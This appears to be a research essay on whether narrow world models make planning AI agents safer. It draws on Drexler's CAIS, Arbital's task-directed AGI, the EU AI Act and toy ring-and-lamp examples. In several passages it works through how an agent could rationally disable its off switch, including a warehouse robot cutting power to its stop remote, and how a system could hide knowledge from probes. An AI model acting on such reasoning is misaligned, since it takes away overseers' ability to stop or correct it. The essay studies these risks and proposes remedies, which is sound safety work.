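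Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, set out on the AI alignment website Arbital, puts the limits on the task. *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that carries out human orders one at a time, each of which it can complete with bounded effort. The entry suggests that this might reduce the problem of safe AI from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". *Behaviorist genie* describes a more specific version that restricts the AI's knowledge directly. The AI may understand machines and materials in great detail, but may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. This would make it less able to manipulate its programmers, or to simulate people in such detail that the simulations had minds of their own. Unlike one of Drexler's services, this AI could know about almost every subject except minds.

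In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) treats narrowness as one of several ways for a system to be safe. Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Their developers would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody can prove fault. A developer could avoid this by showing that a system is narrow, weak, passive or uses little computing power, or that it has strong enough guarantees of safety and control. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would stay under existing regulation without the extra liability.

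Under European law, an AI model's legal duties already depend on how general it is. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10²³ operations of training compute. According to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), models specialized for tasks such as transcription, weather forecasting or gaming fall outside the definition even above that threshold if they lack broader capabilities.

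The legal test concerns what a model can do, not what it has learned about its environment. The threshold also applies only to models that generate language or turn text into images or video. An agent like MuZero outputs moves, so it wouldn't meet the threshold however broad its world model became.

### The argument in four premises

For an agent that plans with a world model, the argument that narrowness makes it safer has four premises:

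1. A planner can pursue only outcomes that its model predicts.
2. A model trained for one task predicts only what that task needs.
3. Further training keeps the model narrow.
4. Someone can check that the model is narrow.

If all four hold, an agent trained only to move around the ring can't make plans that involve the lamp. Drexler comes closest to making this argument, but he presents narrowness as one of several control measures and doesn't claim that any one of them would be enough.

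The premise about planning is nearly true by definition. An agent that searches the dead-switch model for a way to light the lamp won't find one. But agents also act on learned habits, and model-free agents act only on habits. Suppose some of an agent's habits happen to keep people away from its off switch. People will then interrupt it less often, it will earn more reward, and training will strengthen those habits. The agent would protect its off switch without predicting what the switch does. The premise therefore covers only the outcomes that an agent reaches by searching its model.

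The claim that a task-trained model predicts only what its task needs is less secure. Value equivalence allows a model to leave things out, but doesn't force it to. Drexler's point about resources gives a model some reason to do so, and training apparently narrowed the model of Alver and Precup's agent, which learned to ignore irrelevant coloured balls. But the strength of that reason depends on how much capacity a detail takes up. A large network needs almost no extra capacity to record whether one lamp is lit, and a reconstruction loss like Dreamer's penalizes the model for leaving it out.

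Withholding the information, which Drexler also recommends, is more reliable. If neither the training data nor the agent's camera ever shows the lamp, and nothing else depends on it, the agent can't learn about it. Drexler accepts that a system may infer some of what its designers withheld, but expects these inferences to be limited.

They would go quite far on the ring with the door, which is open only while the lamp is lit. Suppose the agent can't see the lamp and starts with a 50% chance that it is lit. A step through the open door fails one time in ten, and a step into the closed door always fails. After one failed step, the chance that the lamp is lit falls to 9%. An agent that learns to press the switch at that point is tracking the lamp, even though its designers hid the lamp from it.

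The behaviorist genie has the same problem on a larger scale. People affect most of their surroundings, so an AI that models traffic or prices is partly modeling people. Arbital acknowledges that the designers would need a reliable way to tell when the AI is modeling a human, even indirectly through something that humans partly affect. In a comment there, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also argued that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people has a deep flaw that will probably cause trouble in some other way.

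### More training and imperfect checks

Training on a fixed task can extend a model to weaker and weaker influences on the reward, although more weight on a single target didn't broaden the model in Vakalis's experiments. As an agent improves, smaller effects start to matter. Suppose that at each moment there is a one in a thousand chance that someone switches the agent off for good. This lowers the value of standing at position 0 from 10 to 9.91. While the agent's value estimates are wrong by 0.5, learning about the off switch barely improves them. Once they are accurate to within 0.01, ignoring the off switch may be the largest source of error left.

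The developer can prevent this by stopping training before deploying the agent. Drexler stresses that digital systems can separate learning from performance, so a deployed system needn't learn anything from its work. But an agent like AdA can still learn new rules through memory alone, so the developer would also have to clear its memory between tasks. Drexler suggests this when discussing how to stop AI systems from colluding.

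Checking for narrowness is difficult because the developer has to show that the system lacks certain information. Drexler suggests training a second network to extract a given kind of information from the first. If this fails, the information probably isn't there, unless the system represents it in a way that conceals it. A system too narrow to know about its testers would have no reason to conceal anything, but the developer can't assume the system is that narrow, because the test is meant to establish that.

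It also makes more sense to test directly for the most dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of the off switch and of the people who control it, than to test variables at random. Suppose testers pick 50 variables at random from a list of 1,000 and find that the agent knows nothing about any of them. They can then be 95% confident only that it knows about fewer than roughly 6% of the list. The agent could still know about nearly 60 variables, including the off switch.

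### A single task can involve the off switch

A narrow task may require a model of the very things that a developer would most like to leave out. Suppose the reward on the ring is still 1 for each moment at position 0, but an overseer now switches the agent off for good with probability 0.05 at each moment. Staying at position 0 is then worth

1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.90

instead of 10. To get this value right, the model has to allow for the overseer, although the reward function mentions only position 0.

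If the agent can disable the off switch by giving up one moment's reward, it will go on to collect the full 10 as long as the overseer doesn't act during that moment. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55, so an agent that plans well for this one simple reward will disable it. Other tasks could give an agent similar reasons to model its power supply or the people who assign its work.

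One reply is that the developer can change how interruptions count in training. When the overseer stops the agent, the training program can use the agent's estimate of its future reward instead of zero. Staying at position 0 is then worth 10 again, while giving up a moment's reward to disable the switch is worth 9. The agent no longer has a reason to disable the switch, and the overseer no longer affects the values the model has to get right.

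Shortening the agent's horizon also removes its incentive to disable the switch in this example. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying at position 0 is worth 1.90 despite the overseer, while disabling the switch is worth 0.95. Arbital's bounded tasks have a similar effect, because an agent that will soon finish its task has little to gain from securing its future.

These remedies are limited because the developer has to recognize every kind of interruption in the training data, many useful tasks need a long horizon, and the program can't fill in a resource that the agent really needs. For example, a robot that charges itself has to know about chargers, and if people sometimes unplug them, it also needs some model of those people.

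The objection is weakest for closed tasks. Nothing outside the board affects MuZero's reward in Go, so its model doesn't need to represent the computer it runs on or the people who run it. Drexler likewise considers expertise in theorem proving or engineering design less worrying than flexible action in the physical world. Specialization is most convincing as a safety property for closed tasks, and much less convincing for a robot that works among people.

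### A narrow model can't foresee side effects

An agent whose model leaves out the lamp can't plan to use it, but it also can't plan to leave it alone. The best policy for position 0, which keeps pressing the switch there, flips the lamp about 90 times in 100 moments. If someone is trying to read by the lamp, the agent constantly disrupts their reading in a way its model can't predict.

Penalizing the flips doesn't prevent them if the model isn't retrained. Suppose the developer subtracts 1 from the reward for every flip. The dead-switch model predicts no flips, so the planner still chooses to stand at position 0, with a predicted reward of 10. The actual reward is 1, because the penalties total 9, while walking round the ring would have earned 2.95. To avoid the damage, the agent needs a model of the lamp, and the simplest way to provide one is to include the penalty in training. Each side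 effect that the developer wants the agent to avoid therefore makes its model broader.

Drexler's report proposes using optimization to remove off-task modeling, but it also proposes an objective that penalizes unintended effects on people. These proposals are in tension because a system can't take those effects into account when planning unless it can predict them.

In the discussion on Arbital, Christiano doubted that an AI could follow an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what its user would consider harm. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could instead try to affect as little as possible and report any large effects it expected, so that people could check them. It could then make a burrito without predicting what anyone would think about the long-term effects of burrito-making AI. This might remove the need for a detailed model of human opinion, but the AI would still need a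 model of whatever it was trying not to affect.

A better reply is that the broad knowledge can go in a separate system. Drexler suggests training models on large collections of text and video to predict human approval and disapproval, so that they could flag plans people would object to. The agent could then stay narrow while a broader system that doesn't act checks its plans. This may be the most practical answer to the objection, but the combined system's safety would depend on how good the checker is and whether the agent has to obey it, rather than on what the system doesn't know.

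### Fine-tuning can make a narrow model broad

Even if a model is narrow today, someone may be able to broaden it with little new data. On the ring, an agent that presses the switch twice has a 99% chance of seeing the lamp change at least once. If the network learns one rule for all eight states, a hundred presses are enough to estimate the switch's success rate with a typical error of 0.03.

Anand and colleagues' MuZero agents and Hansen and Wang's model could also be fine-tuned with fairly little additional training, but neither experiment measured how quickly a deliberately narrow model learns about the variables it left out.

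The amount of fine-tuning a narrow model needs matters less than how it compares with the training a new agent would need. If broadening the narrow model takes as much training as starting from scratch, the narrow model doesn't help someone who wants a broad one. This is true of the dead-switch model if the new reward depends only on the lamp, because nothing it has learned about movement is useful. But if the narrow model has already learned to see, move and handle objects, a few recordings might be enough to add a dangerous skill. Aguirre defines narrow AI partly by its need for retraining before it can do new tasks, and how much protection this offers depends on how much retraining it takes.

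Who might do the retraining also matters. A company that keeps a model's weights private and frozen can decide whether to broaden the model, but once the weights are public, anyone can retrain it to make it broader.

Rules based on computation may not catch fine-tuning that makes a specialized model broader. According to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A similar rule for specialized models would miss any fine-tuning that broadened a model with less computation than the threshold.

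### Broad models that don't act

The opposite approach keeps the knowledge and removes the agent. Richens and colleagues mention several proposals for passive oracles, including one by Bengio and colleagues (2025). These systems are essentially world models that predict what would happen but have no goals of their own and take no actions. Arbital lists oracles, which only answer questions, as one type of task-directed AI. A passive system could also qualify for Aguirre's exemption from strict liability, even if its knowledge were very general.

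This approach avoids unforeseen damage. A full model of the ring would predict the lamp's flips under the plan to press the switch 100 times, so a person could reject the plan.

But a full model is also what an agent needs to pursue any goal. On the ring, adding a simple planner and a reward for a lit lamp would turn the oracle into an agent that earns the maximum of 8.90. The oracle is safe only while nobody adds them, whereas the dead-switch model could not be used this way without more training. Drexler similarly concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe AI services and unsafe general agents.

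Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a broad model of the environment from an existing agent and using it to check that agent's plans. Several safety proposals need an accurate model to check plans before an agent acts, but people may not be able to build one for a complicated environment. A capable goal-conditioned agent's choices determine such a model, so people could extract it instead. The extracted model would be most accurate for agents that succeed at long sequences of goals, which are also the agents whose plans most need checking. Richens and colleagues call for extraction methods that would work at a larger scale than their own small experiment.

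Extraction would be of little use for checking a narrow agent. If the agent plans with the dead-switch model, extraction would yield a model in which pressing the switch never changes the lamp, and a checker relying on this result would approve the plan to press it 100 times.

The same failure could be useful as a test of narrowness. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts almost optimally by the standards of its own model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is correct. A result of zero for the lamp would then be evidence, though not proof, that the agent doesn't know how the switch works. An agent that plans badly may know more than its choices reveal, and probing its internal state might uncover the rest. The test also works only on agents that accept goals as inputs, and many single-purpose agents don't.

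### How added tasks affect the argument

An agent's planner can't pursue what its model doesn't predict, no matter how many tasks the agent trains on. The model may still predict only what its training requires, but that now includes everything required by any of the tasks. One reward for a lit lamp can add more to a model than any number of rewards for position, so limiting the number of tasks would be a poor way to keep the model narrow. It would be better to limit which variables the tasks depend on.

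Added tasks most weaken the premise that further training keeps the model narrow. In Vakalis's experiments, each independent target added a variable to the model. A network that learns a separate model for each task might keep its old model as narrow as before, but the developer would have to test for this, and the network would still contain the new knowledge.

Tasks that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to carry boxes around people who sometimes stop it with a remote control, and also learns to reset circuit breakers. It can learn from the first task that being stopped with the remote lowers its reward, and from the second how to cut power to the remote's receiver. A developer who checked each task separately could miss this danger.

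Multi-task agents are in one way easier to test for narrowness. Many of them take a description of the task as input, so testers can give them a new task without rebuilding the reward predictor. If the agent succeeds, it isn't narrow with respect to that task. Failure is harder to interpret, since the agent may have misunderstood the description.

### What a developer could report

Yu and colleagues argue that a world model can be accurate only relative to a declared set of policies, values and outcomes, and that researchers often claim more about their models than their tests support. The same standard could apply to narrowness. A developer who claims that a model is narrow should list the variables it is supposed to lack and report tests for them. The table shows what four such tests would find on the ring for an agent trained on a reward for position 0, depending on whether it had the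 dead-switch model or a full model.

| Measurement | Dead-switch model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Score after replanning for a lit lamp (best possible 8.90, random actions 4.45) | 4.45 | 8.90 |
| Accuracy of a lamp probe on the state the model predicts after a press | 10% | 90% |
| Experience needed to learn the lamp reward, compared with training from scratch | About the same | Much less |
| Reward expected and earned when each flip of the lamp costs 1 | Expects 10, earns 1 | Expects 2.95, earns 2.95 |

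As in the earlier tests, a low replanning score is evidence that the world model is narrow only if the planner can use the new reward. The testers should also run the same planner with the true dynamics, to rule out weak planning as the cause of the low score.

The testers should fit the probe to internal states computed from real observations, then apply it unchanged to the states that the model predicts. If they fitted it to the predicted states instead, it could learn to correct the dead-switch model's mistake. That model predicts that the lamp never changes, so a probe could score 90% after a press by always giving the opposite answer. The 10% in the table also assumes that the model still records whether the lamp is lit. If it doesn't, the probe can only guess.

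The developer could measure how difficult the model is to fine-tune by reporting how much data and computation it needs to reach, say, 90% of the best possible score on a new reward, each divided by the amount a new network needs. These ratios depend on the fine-tuning method, and someone may later find a method that needs less. It is therefore best to treat them as upper limits on what broadening the model requires, and to have outside testers try to lower them.

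The fourth measurement is related to what Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap. Planners tend to favor plans that lead to situations where the model's predictions are too optimistic, so a model that is accurate on average can still produce a very bad plan. A narrow model looks good on the first three measurements if the aim is to show what the agent can't do, but it looks bad on the fourth. A developer who reported only the first three would leave out the damage the agent might cause by accident.

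### Specialized products with general models inside

The argument from specialization applies mainly to agents that developers build for one purpose from the start. The leading AI systems of 2026 are generalists. Their developers train large models on very broad data and then adapt them to particular jobs.

In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler reviewed the 2019 report after four years of progress in language models. The report had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, but a single general technology turned out to be able to translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler concludes that "generality facilitates specialization", because developers can easily fit a general model to a narrow role. A medical assistant made this way may do only one job, but its underlying model already has knowledge of far more than medicine, which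 contradicts the premise that a specialized model has only the knowledge its task needs.

Drexler had already made a different argument for systems of this kind, that their safety comes from limits on what they do. A translation system benefits from knowing about history, chemistry and sport, but it only turns one text into another, so it would be just as safe if it knew more. This is the more plausible argument for a product built on a general model, but it depends on the limits holding. In the later review, Drexler describes the task focus that fine-tuning and prompting produce as "flawed, but bounded".

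A developer could also use a general model to train a smaller one that can do only the required job. Drexler lists this method, called distillation, as a way to limit how much information a system contains. On the ring, a copy of the best policy for position 0 needs only the rule "press at position 0 and step everywhere else." The copy contains nothing about the lamp, but it has no model to plan with. If someone installed the door, the copy would therefore keep walking into it whenever the lamp was dark.
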